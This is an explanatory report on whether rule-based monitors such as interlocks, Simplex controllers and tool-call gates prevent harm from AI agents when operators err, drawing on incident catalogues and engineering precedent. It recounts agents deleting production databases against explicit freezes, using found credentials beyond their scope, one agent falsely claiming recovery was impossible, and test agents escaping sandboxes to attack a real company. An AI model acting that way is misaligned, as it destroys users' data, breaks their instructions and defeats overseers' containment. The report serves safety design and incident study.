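# Whether independent rule-based safety monitors reduce harm from AI systems when human operators are at fault

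## What is an independent safety monitor, and what is an operator-driven failure?

A safety monitor is a component outside an automated system that checks the system's next action or the state of the world, and can block, replace or stop an action. It is rule-based if it uses logic, limits or physical mechanisms that people wrote or built, with no trained model in the decision. The main alternative is a learned classifier, a model trained to judge whether an action looks dangerous. Factories and railways used rule-based monitors long before they had computers, and developers now place them around AI systems that run commands and change records.

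An AI model can cause harm by doing exactly what somebody told it to do, although people usually worry that it will do something nobody wanted. People order the wrong deletion, issue credentials that grant too much access, stop watching, or switch off the monitor because it is in the way. A fixed rule might still prevent the harm, since it applies no matter who proposed the action. But it might be useless if the person who made the mistake also controls the monitor.

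### A machine that will not start

A computer-controlled lathe cuts metal behind a hinged guard. A switch on the guard cuts power to the motor whenever the guard is open, so the start button does nothing until someone closes the guard. *Guarding (general advice)* (2024), from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, requires that the machine cannot start before the guard is in position and that opening the guard stops the machine or its dangerous part. The international standard ISO 14120, as quoted in Warren Forensics' *The Role of Interlocking Guards in Injury Prevention* (2020), similarly defines an interlocking guard as one where the hazardous functions behind it "cannot operate until the guard is closed".

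The switch is an interlock, a mechanism that prevents an action until a stated condition holds. It works the same way whether the start signal comes from a careless apprentice or a fault in the lathe's software, because it responds only to whether the guard is closed. It protects against only one hazard, the open guard. If the apprentice clamps the workpiece badly and then closes the guard, the lathe will still start.

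### From the lathe to the coding agent

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons about that information partly on its own, and acts in pursuit of goals that a user has set. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers, an agent acts through tool calls. These are structured requests for other software to do something, such as run a command, send a message or delete a record. A gate is a monitor that checks each tool call against rules that someone wrote in advance, and allows or rejects the call before it takes effect.

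Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to track down a bug and gives it access to the production database, which holds live customer records. A gate in front of the database's delete commands rejects any tool call that would delete production records, whether the agent came up with the deletion or the engineer ordered it.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had no gate between its coding agent and its database. On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it ran into a problem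 with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem with an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and the most recent restore point was months old. Both outlets rely on the account of the founder, Jer Crane, who had an interest in where the blame fell, though others could easily check whether the confirmation step was missing.

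### Why a freeze is not an interlock

PocketOS did have rules, in the text that the model received. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the agent's output afterwards, which cited a rule against destructive commands unless the user requested them. An earlier case shows more fully why such rules do not work like the switch on the lathe.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He had declared a "code and action freeze", an order that nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during the freeze.

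The freeze consisted only of written instructions. heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* describes a file, replit.md, with instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and always show proposed changes first. In his own write-up, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Lemkin counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The agent ran the database command `npm run db:push` anyway.

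A model processes an instruction as text, along with the task, the code, the error messages and everything else in front of it. The instruction makes some outputs less likely but does not rule any out. In Replit's design at the time, nothing blocked the model's output from reaching the live data, because the agent had direct access to the production database during development. Lemkin's freeze was like a notice in the workshop asking people to keep the guard shut. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he reached the same conclusion about such services: "There is no way to enforce a code freeze". He added that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

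Headlines repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" at an apparently empty database, but a model's later text about its own action is weak evidence of what caused the action. The agent's output also included the claim that recovery was impossible, yet recovery worked. The damage was also smaller than the press coverage suggests. According to heise online, the app was a demo, though it contained real data, and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

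It is also debatable whether an operator caused this failure. Lemkin gave the right order and the model broke it. But Replit, which configured the service, used one database for preview, testing and production, and Lemkin wrote that it had never occurred to him that these might be the same. So the case is partly a model failure and partly a configuration failure, and wording the freeze better would not have fixed the configuration.

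Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible", which amounts to a demand for an interlock, and the company then built something close to one. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now cannot modify the production database and can view live data only through a read-only copy. The new barrier restricts users much less than it restricts the agent. A user can manually turn on editing of production data. When the user publishes a new version, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database are also applied to production if the user approves them. A user who has renamed a column must confirm the rename when publishing, or the data in that column will be lost.

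### Three kinds of independence

A monitor is independent to the degree that it does not share causes of failure, information or control with what it monitors. It can be independent in one of these respects and quite dependent in another. Engineers value independence because two devices that fail for unrelated reasons seldom fail together.

Technical independence means that the monitor has its own sensors, code and hardware. In a chemical plant, the emergency shutdown system reads its own thermometers and closes its own valves, separately from the equipment that runs the plant. The engineer's gate has technical independence if it runs on a separate server with its own credentials, but very little if it is a script in a folder that the agent can edit. The separation is meant to prevent common-cause failure, in which one event disables both the system and its protection. PocketOS had a failure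 of this kind with its backups, which were on the same storage volume as the data, so deleting the volume removed both.

A monitor has informational independence when it has its own source of facts. A gate that runs on its own server still lacks this independence if it relies on the agent to report whether a command affects staging or production. The agent at PocketOS, judging by its later output, had guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. A gate that relied on the agent's label would have allowed the deletion while working as designed. The engineer can cause the same failure by entering the wrong database in a configuration file that both the agent and the gate read. To catch the error, the gate has to query the database directly to identify it.

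Organisational independence means that someone else controls the monitor's settings. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* is an older precedent for separating this from technical independence. It discusses the teams that check software for projects such as the Space Shuttle, and divides their independence into technical, managerial and financial. The checking team should use people who did not build the software, form its own understanding of the problem, decide for itself what to test, and have a budget that the developers do not control. The committee considers a team barely independent if it sits inside the developer's organisation and reports to the same managers, however capable its members are.

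The committee reported that the Air Force had found that a checking team's findings took longer to arrive the further the team was from daily work. Similarly, if a colleague in another department must approve every change to the gate's rules, the engineer may have to wait to do a legitimate clean-up of old accounts. If the engineer can change the rules alone, the clean-up happens at once, but the gate is then independent of the agent and not of the engineer.

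### Five ways an operator can cause the harm

An AI system's operator is the person or organisation that configures, instructs or supervises it. In the running example, the operators are the engineer and the company behind them. An operator-driven failure is harm caused mainly by what an operator ordered, configured, failed to watch or switched off. Researchers in AI control, a branch of AI safety, study whether safeguards hold when the model works against them, whereas in this report the untrusted party is the operator.

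Blame is often hard to divide. Wang and colleagues studied 695 documented incidents and concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how someone deployed it as well as on the model. When judging a monitor, though, blame matters less than whether the failure leads to an action the monitor can try to stop or affects the monitor itself.

A wrong command is an operator-driven failure that still goes through the gate's check. The engineer means to clear the test database but names the production database by mistake, and the agent obeys. The mistake hasn't affected the gate, so it rejects the deletion as it would any other. But the gate can't distinguish this deletion from one the company wants, so a rule this blunt will block both.

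When an operator sets a wrong configuration or grants overly broad permissions, a monitor may still be able to prevent harm, or the error may defeat the monitor too. Wang and colleagues report that in 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent set out to fix a bug with elevated access inherited from an engineer. That access let it bypass the two-person sign-off Amazon required for production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours. The PocketOS token would likewise have let the agent bypass the gate in the running example. The agent asked the cloud provider to remove the storage underneath the database, so a gate that checked only delete commands sent to the database would not have caught the request. When permissions are too broad, a monitor may still be able to prevent harm only if it covers every route to that harm. A configuration error in the gate's own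 rules, such as leaving the production database off the list of protected ones, disables the monitor directly.

In a lapse of supervision, the operator stops watching the system but hasn't given a bad order or broken anything. The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected include a fatal trip in a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. After months of routine use, the driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes. A rule-based monitor probably has its clearest advantage in this kind of failure, because the harmful action still passes through the gate, which checks the four-hundredth command the same way it checked the first. The advantage disappears if the gate can only ask the engineer for approval, because that returns the decision to the person who has stopped paying attention.

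When an operator bypasses a safeguard, the operator disables the monitor itself. For example, an engineer with a large migration to finish at midnight might turn off a gate that keeps blocking it, then forget to turn it back on. Nothing would then check what the agent deletes the following week, however good the rules are. Machine operators bypass safeguards too. In HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a small study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, managers and workers alike described defeating the interlocks as the norm. It happened most during setting up, test runs, clearing metal shavings and removing rough edges, when a closed guard presumably gets in the way. HSE warns that the findings may not generalise to the rest of the industry. The current international standard on guard interlocks, which the British Standards Institution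 (BSI) publishes as *Safety of machinery* (2026), has a chapter on designs that reduce the motivation to defeat the device and an annex on the motivation itself.

In deliberate misuse, the operator wants the harm. An engineer leaving the company, for example, might tell the agent to destroy the customer records. The gate checks this order as it would a mistaken one, unless the engineer controls the gate's settings and can bypass it first. Someone who typed the wrong name will usually be glad of the block, but someone who meant the order will try again in another form, perhaps by having the agent overwrite every record with blanks instead of deleting them. An outsider with the operator's access is in the same position. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who reached the dashboard of a trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until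 about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. A gate that identifies people by their login would have treated that attacker as the operator.

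## How often do operators, rather than AI models, cause the harm?

Nobody knows how often operators cause the harm, for example by giving a wrong command or misconfiguring the system. Calculating a rate would require a count of all uses of AI systems, including the uneventful ones, and no public record has one. Researchers can sort collections of reported incidents by cause, but this only gives operators' share of the reported cases, which depends on which cases people reported and on the rule for picking one cause when there were several.

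### What the incident studies counted

Wang and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University, began with 3,754 records from two public repositories of AI incidents. They searched these for incidents involving agents and removed duplicates, which left 950 candidates. They then excluded 255, for example because the system was not really an agent or had caused no actual harm, and studied the remaining 695. To check the search, they sampled 280 of the records it had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed around 230 cases.

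The incidents were sorted by how much the agent did alone and by what broke down between it and the people around it. In 453 incidents, a person took part at every step. In the other 242, the high-autonomy cases, the agent took the lead while the person delegated, approved or watched. The breakdowns fall into twelve failure modes, and one incident can involve several. In the most common mode, which occurred in 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what its user thought they had delegated. In 60 incidents, someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those were high-autonomy cases.

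None of the twelve modes records who was at fault. An agent that exceeds its task may have misread a clear request, or it may have had access that its operator should never have granted, and Wang and colleagues count both the same way. In one case, a request worded as routine administration led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. The firm required no approval before the export, so the requester, the model and the firm all contributed. Wang and colleagues say that deployment matters as well as the model, but they base this on their interpretation of the cases, not on a count. They draw no conclusions from the relative sizes of their categories, because the repositories include only cases that became public.

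Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University (a different Wang) address the question more directly in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They collected 253 agent incidents first reported since January 2025, checked each against the most detailed source they could open, and kept 199, assigning each a single root cause. Of these, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product, so the 72 incidents that involved harm in real use are a better guide to what goes wrong in practice.

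| Root cause | What happened | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | The agent followed text that an attacker had planted, for example in a web page | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | The agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | The agent left the scope of its task | 27 | 10 |
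| Wrong target | The agent acted on the wrong environment, file, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | The agent broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 | 7 |
| All other causes | Malicious tools, invented facts and a few rarer causes | 30 | 9 |

Only 10 of the 72 cases had an attacker. In the other 62, according to Wang, Alam and colleagues, the agent was carrying out its task and overlooked some everyday danger in its surroundings, such as its tests and the live site using the same database. Wrong targets and unchecked authority together account for 44 cases. In both categories, an operator could often have prevented the harm by keeping test data apart from live data or granting narrower access. The agent broke a rule that its user had spelled out in only seven cases.

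The labels don't establish that operators cause about 60% of the harm, because an operator who could have prevented a failure did not necessarily cause it. Also, where a report named several causes, the labellers took the one closest to the agent's decision, so a deletion of the wrong database counts as a wrong target even if the order was unclear. The labels are also somewhat unstable. Two language models assigned them, and a third settled disagreements. One of the researchers read 30 incidents and agreed with the root cause every time, but when a model labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the first labels, it chose a different root cause for 17.

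The catalogue also leaves out incidents caused by operators alone, because it includes only those in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. For example, it excludes the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show, which was attributed to an AI agent in one headline, because the broadcaster investigated and concluded that the cause was human error.

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to separate developers' errors from other causes. They took 214 workplace incidents from the AI Incident Database, one of the two repositories that the Carnegie Mellon researchers used. They also surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about the traits an AI system should have for particular tasks, such as being practical or imaginative. They then used a language model to assess,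 from news reports, whether each system had shown a trait that workers did not want and whether the incident would still have happened without it. By this method, an unwanted trait contributed to the harm in 179 of the 214 incidents.

The study attributes a failure to developers if the developers it surveyed had preferred the unwanted trait. It counts each task in each incident separately and puts the developers' share at 73.6%, although its own counts (293 out of 378) would give 77.5%. The remaining quarter includes every failure in which workers and developers wanted the same thing, whatever the cause, so it can't be read as the operators' share. Operators can also have a part in failures that the study attributes to developers. For an urgent court filing, a South African legal team used a research tool that invented case law. In the study's terms the tool was too imaginative, and the method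 would not register whether the lawyers had checked the citations. The rule also relies on developers' general preferences, which are weak evidence of what the makers of a particular tool decided.

Better coding rules would not fully solve this, because much of the evidence never becomes public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the databases usually lack the agent's activity logs, the user's prompts and the model's written reasoning. Without the prompt, an investigator can't tell whether the operator gave a bad order or the model misread a good one. Companies rarely supply the missing information. The AI Incident Database began recording official responses in 2023, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found one for only 5.8% of the incidents added since then.

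### The thirteen-hour outage at Amazon

In December 2025, a cost-tracking tool at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down after engineers had let the company's Kiro agent make changes. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters, but the company disputes the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a February 2026 Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. A 13-hour AWS outage followed an AI coding agent's decision to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon's tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", after engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervening.

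Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. It also said that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement the claim that the agent had deleted a production environment.

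Amazon's statements about a second outage seem to conflict. Financial Express' *Amazon's AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report* quotes the company as telling the Financial Times, "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error". Amazon then publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The statements are consistent if the second event happened outside AWS's customer-facing services, which is roughly what Amazon had told the Financial Times.

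Both descriptions of the December outage can be true, since Amazon explained why the deletion was possible and the Financial Times described the AI agent's decision to delete the environment. The deletion would have failed if the engineer had held narrower permissions, and the excessive permissions would have done no harm that day if the agent had picked a smaller repair. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could also have deleted it, but that doesn't show how likely an experienced engineer would have been to do so. The company said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statement gives no figures.

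The accounts also differ on whether a second person had to approve the agent's actions, which matters for monitors. Wang and colleagues say the agent bypassed a two-person sign-off. According to The Decoder, the engineers in both cases did not need a second person's approval, though Amazon would normally require it. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards. So either a check existed and the engineer's access let the agent past it, or the check did not apply to that access. Amazon also says that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default. Somebody must therefore have approved the deletion or changed the default, unless the request failed to appear. Amazon has not said which of these happened.

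A similar argument followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had several outages. A briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and said that best practices and safeguards for new uses of the technology were not yet fully established (Ars Technica, 2026, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, citing the Financial Times). Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a case in which an AI agent had taken inaccurate advice from an old internal wiki. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI and that the cause was unrelated to AI. It said its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have".

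Amazon conceded more in that sentence than it did in February. A person made a mistake, and a system Amazon had built let the mistake spread.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In some cases the operator is the laboratory that built the model. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, test environments it meant to seal off from one another and from the outside world, but the separation failed. Wang, Alam and colleagues summarise an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had reached internal datasets and service credentials.

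OpenAI contributed to this as the operator. It ran the test, some of the agents had an impossible task, and flaws in its infrastructure gave them a way out. The models also contributed, because they attacked a real company, Hugging Face, while working on a test, and no person had directed them at it. An investigator could correctly call this either a containment failure or a model failure.

The Texas A&M catalogue contains 30 incidents from AI companies' own evaluations and labels 21 of them as goal overreach, which suggests a fault in the model. These labels will nearly always leave out the role of whoever built the test environment, because they are assigned to the cause closest to the agent's decision. In the Amazon outage, a misconfiguration gave an agent too much access, whereas at OpenAI the flaws were in the barrier meant to contain the agents, so a second safeguard with the same flaws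 would not have helped.

### When "operator error" is a design error

Safety researchers were debating blame long before AI agents existed, and some distrust the whole category of operator error. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, argues that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs, so a company has to change the environment to reduce errors. If a control panel has two identical switches side by side, someone will eventually press the wrong one. If an investigator blames "operator error" and retrains that person, the next operator will still face the same switches. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's argument to AI.

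Sidney Dekker adds that investigators keep blaming people because they know the outcome, so they look for what the operator did wrong rather than what made sense to the operator at the time. After PocketOS lost its database, the broad access token looked like an obvious danger, but it presumably looked less obvious to whoever created it to manage internet domains. Dobbe also reports Madeleine Elish's criticism that frontline operators take the blame for failures of a larger system over which they had little or no control. Requiring a human to approve each of an agent's actions can have this effect, since it makes the approver answerable for decisions they may have had only seconds to consider.

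The best-known statistic about operator error is that drivers cause about 94% of car crashes. It comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, they recorded a "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash hard to avoid. In a 2015 summary, the agency assigned that reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, and to the vehicle and the surroundings in about 2% each. Promoters of self-driving cars then used the figure to suggest that automation could prevent nearly all crashes.

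The agency's own summary does not support that reading. In it, the agency explains that the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events and should not be taken as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. Suppose a driver turns across traffic at a junction where a hedge hides oncoming cars, and crashes. The critical reason will be the driver's misjudgement, though cutting the hedge might have prevented the crash. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the federal government, publicly asked the transport department to stop using the figure. She argued that it relieved everyone but drivers of responsibility for safety.

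Homendy's criticism seems right to me as far as the word "cause" goes, but it does not make the figure worthless. 

The last failure before a crash is also the last point at which the crash can be prevented. Automatic brakes can stop a car whether the driver was careless or a high hedge blocked the view. The 94% figure is therefore poor evidence about blame, but somewhat better evidence about where a device that acts at the final moment might help.

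The same problem affects the counts of agent incidents. The crash investigators picked the last failure before the impact, which was nearly always the driver's. The labellers for Wang, Alam and colleagues picked the cause closest to the agent's decision, so most of their labels describe something the agent did. If the investigators had focused on the machine and the labellers on the person, the two results might have been quite different.

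Investigators can find fault with both the operator and the system. After the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the driver had hardly touched the wheel, the company stressed that drivers must stay engaged while using Autopilot. The National Transportation Safety Board, as Dobbe quotes it, acknowledged errors by both the Tesla driver and the truck driver. But it also found that the car's design "permitted the car driver's overreliance on the automation", and that the system could not identify a truck crossing its path. The design had allowed the driver to remain inattentive for most of the trip.

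Leveson's objection explains slips and lapses of attention much better than deliberate misuse, since an employee who wants to destroy customer records has not been misled by a confusing screen. It is also not an argument against monitors in general, because an interlock is one way of changing the environment in which people work, as Leveson recommends, but it is an argument against using a monitor as an excuse to leave a bad design alone. Replit could have put a gate in front of a database that served both testing and production, but separating the two removed the hazard for every tool and every user.

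### How much of the premise the evidence supports

There is no good evidence on whether operators cause most of the harm from AI systems. The available evidence does support the weaker claim that operators' decisions contribute to many of the serious agent failures on record. Amazon, for example, blamed its own access controls, and the agent at PocketOS found a token with far more permissions than its purpose required. Most of the real-world cases in the Texas A&M catalogue involved no attacker.

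Operators' true share of the harm could be larger than the collections suggest. If an engineer names the wrong database and the agent deletes it, the company will probably treat this as an ordinary human mistake, and nobody will file it as an AI incident. The share could also be smaller, because a company that makes an AI tool has a reason to blame the user, as Amazon had with Kiro. Customers who have lost their data have a reason to blame the tool.

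If a harm required both an operator's error and a model's bad decision, blocking the resulting action would have prevented it. Evaluating a monitor therefore doesn't require deciding which of the two was to blame, only whether the action reached a working monitor and whether the monitor's rules covered it.

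## How does a rule-based monitor decide when to step in?

A monitor must step in early enough to prevent harm, but not so early that it gets in the way of useful work. For a moving machine, engineers time the intervention by working backwards from the last point at which the machine can still reach a safe state. For a software agent, that point often comes before a command runs.

### The Simplex architecture

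The controller that performs best is often too complicated for anyone to prove safe. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), by the University of Illinois computer scientist Lui Sha, addresses this problem. His design, the Simplex architecture, lets the complicated controller run the machine alongside a simpler one that engineers can verify. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

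The complicated controller, which nobody has to trust, normally chooses the commands. The simple controller is a fallback that performs worse and may do nothing except stop the machine. Engineers calculate the set of states from which the fallback can still recover, and a switch gives it control before the machine leaves that set. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes the rule as rejecting any command that might lead to instability and accepting every other command. This only requires working out whether the fallback could still recover after a command, so nobody has to define a correct command, which is often impossible.

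*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) also specifies that from every state in the set, the fallback must have a safe action that leads to another state in the set. Otherwise, the fallback might protect the machine for a moment and then have no safe action left.

How engineers find the boundary depends on the machine. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built monitors for two small machines controlled by neural networks. One was a motor-driven balancing pole, with equations simple enough that the researchers could calculate a region from which the fallback would always bring the pole back upright. The other was a wheeled rover. Its surroundings are harder to put into equations, so they used a safety envelope, which sets fixed limits on things like speed and distance from obstacles. The researchers also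 warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can make a machine unstable. One remedy is to return control to the neural network only once the machine is well inside the boundary.

The fallback can be very simple if the machine can stop safely. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls it a safe failure when a failed train stops. An aircraft has to keep flying, so according to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The 777's newer and more complex controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the older laws can handle.

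According to *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), engineers who put an AI controller in such a design must show that the monitor detects when the system is outside its bounds and hands over control in time, that the fallback can then avoid an unsafe state, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the fallback fail. They don't have to show that the AI itself is safe, which is why the design still attracts researchers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models.

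### A warehouse robot that has to stop

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a shelf at 2 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 2 m/s every second. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the robot needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m to stop. If the brakes start working 0.3 seconds after the sensor reading, the robot covers another 0.6 m at 2 m/s before it begins to slow. The monitor must therefore act when the shelf is at least 1.6 m away. If it waited until 1.5 m, the robot would hit the shelf at about 0.6 m/s.

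In Simplex terms the brakes are the fallback, and the recoverable set contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves enough room to stop. With speed v, deceleration a, delay t and a margin e for sensor error, the monitor brakes when the measured distance falls to

d = v²/(2a) + vt + e

At 1 m/s the first two terms add up to only 0.55 m, so a shelf 1 m away is too close for a fast robot but not for a slow one.

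The margin allows for sensor error. If readings can be off by 0.2 m either way, the monitor has to brake at a reading of 1.8 m, in case the true distance is only 1.6 m. But the sensor may also read 0.2 m short, and then the robot brakes with the shelf still 2 m away. If its normal route turns off 1.9 m before the shelf, the robot will sometimes brake on that route, which it would never do with a perfect sensor. With an error of 0.5 m, it could brake up to 2.6 m away. Each extra centimetre of sensor error can make the robot brake two centimetres farther from the shelf, because the error counts once in the margin and once in the reading.

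The numbers in the example are close to those in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), which describes a framework that Amazon Robotics is developing and has yet to test in the field. The robots travel at up to 2 m/s, and in 95% of cases a stop command must follow within 0.1 seconds of detecting a person within braking distance. The framework also treats needless stops as a hazard, because they cause downtime. To avoid some of them, it requires the robot to slow to 1 m/s within 2 m of a person and to 0.5 m/s within 1 m, since a slower robot needs much less room to stop.

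The formula works only if the numbers people put into it are accurate. In a scenario Negri describes, a warehouse runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the processing delay rises from 0.022 to 0.18 seconds although no component has failed. At 2 m/s, this adds about 0.32 m to the distance the robot needs, more than the whole margin in the example. If a worker instead loads the robot so heavily that it brakes only half as hard, it needs 2.6 m, and a monitor that still brakes at 1.8 m will let it hit the shelf at about 1.3 m/s. In both cases, the operator causes the failure by changing the conditions the monitor's designers assumed, without altering the monitor itself.

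The example also assumes the obstacle stands still. The robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers almost 2 m. A monitor that allows for this has to brake while the person is still more than 3.5 m away, so it would brake constantly in a busy aisle.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

A monitor would make fewer needless stops with better information, but the best information often comes from the learned components it is supposed to guard against. Safety standards normally forbid the monitor from using those components because a fault in the AI could then spread to the monitor. Bansal and colleagues propose an exception under stated conditions.

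They started from an earlier design for self-driving cars called Perception Simplex, in which a simple geometric program checks laser measurements for obstacles that the car's learned detector has missed. The program is certain to find any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and this gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But its only response is a full stop, and because it has no information about lanes, it may brake for a car parked in the next lane.

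In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor also receives the lane boundaries from the car's learned lane detector. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the lane boundaries because lane detection and obstacle detection are separate branches of the software, and neither feeds into the other. They do not let it use output from any stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could make the detector miss an obstacle and also give the monitor wrong information. They also exclude anything calculated from the detector's output, because that would create a loop their proof does not cover.

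Under these conditions, they prove that if only the obstacle detector fails, the car is as safe as it was with the older monitor. If lane detection fails too, the new monitor is riskier than the older one, though no riskier than having no monitor. For instance, if every fault had a 50% chance of spreading to the next stage, the car would fail 50% of the time with the older monitor, 62.5% with the new one and 75% with none.

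They tested the designs in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each setup. They made the car ignore obstacles by replaying the actions it had taken on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car without a monitor crashed every time, and both monitors always stopped it. When the obstacle was in the next lane, there were no crashes, but the car finished its route in one of ten runs with the older monitor and seven of ten with the new one. In a second simulator, they sent the monitor's constraints back to the planner so that the planner could change the route before the monitor had to brake. The car then finished 29 of 39 runs.

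The results show that lane information can prevent many needless stops, at least when every obstacle is stationary and the lane detector is right, as the tests assumed. The condition of separate branches rules out one function feeding the other, but both could still depend on the same earlier stage. In the test, a single driving model produced both the lanes and the obstacles, so one fault could plausibly corrupt both, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The monitor is also no longer purely rule-based, because a trained model now helps determine when it brakes.

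### The gate as a function

A robot is still moving after a monitor rejects a command, so it needs a fallback controller to stop it. A gate for a software agent can often do without one, because rejecting a database command usually leaves the records unchanged. Exceptions include a data migration that has already deleted the old copy when the gate blocks the step that writes the new one.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function:

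g(tool_name, args, db_state) → {allow, reject}

One study examined an AI agent that handles customer service for a simulated airline. The study's rule-based monitors, called gates, decide whether to step in based on the name of the tool, the arguments the agent wants to give it and the current contents of the database. For example, the airline's cancellation tool cancels any reservation that exists, even if the written policy forbids it, and returns no error. One gate looks up the reservation first and checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. If the policy forbids the cancellation, the gate stops the tool from running and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else. The gate changes no data and uses no model, so the same inputs always give the same answer.

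A gate for the engineer's coding agent in the running example could look like this:

```
gate(tool_name, args, state):
    if tool_name is not "delete_records":
        return allow
    if state.environment(args.database) is "test":
        return allow
    return reject: "deletion is allowed only in test databases"
```

The gate gets the environment from the database server, not from the agent. The rule allows deletion only in databases marked as test, so it also protects a database that nobody labeled. The first condition is much looser because it allows every tool with a different name, including one that deletes the disk that stores the database. *KAIJU* (2026), a design for running agents, instead rejects any tool that is not on a list of permitted tools.

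Some gates can ask a person to confirm an action, as well as allow or deny it. In *Agentao* (2026), software for running agents, the gate returns allow, deny or prompt, and it applies fixed safety checks before the ordinary rules. A prompt is weaker than a rejection at stopping a mistaken order, because the person who confirms the order may be the one who made the mistake.

### The nine-second deletion

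In April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds, according to Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that the request had valid credentials, so the company's interface executed it as it would have for a person at a terminal or an automated script.

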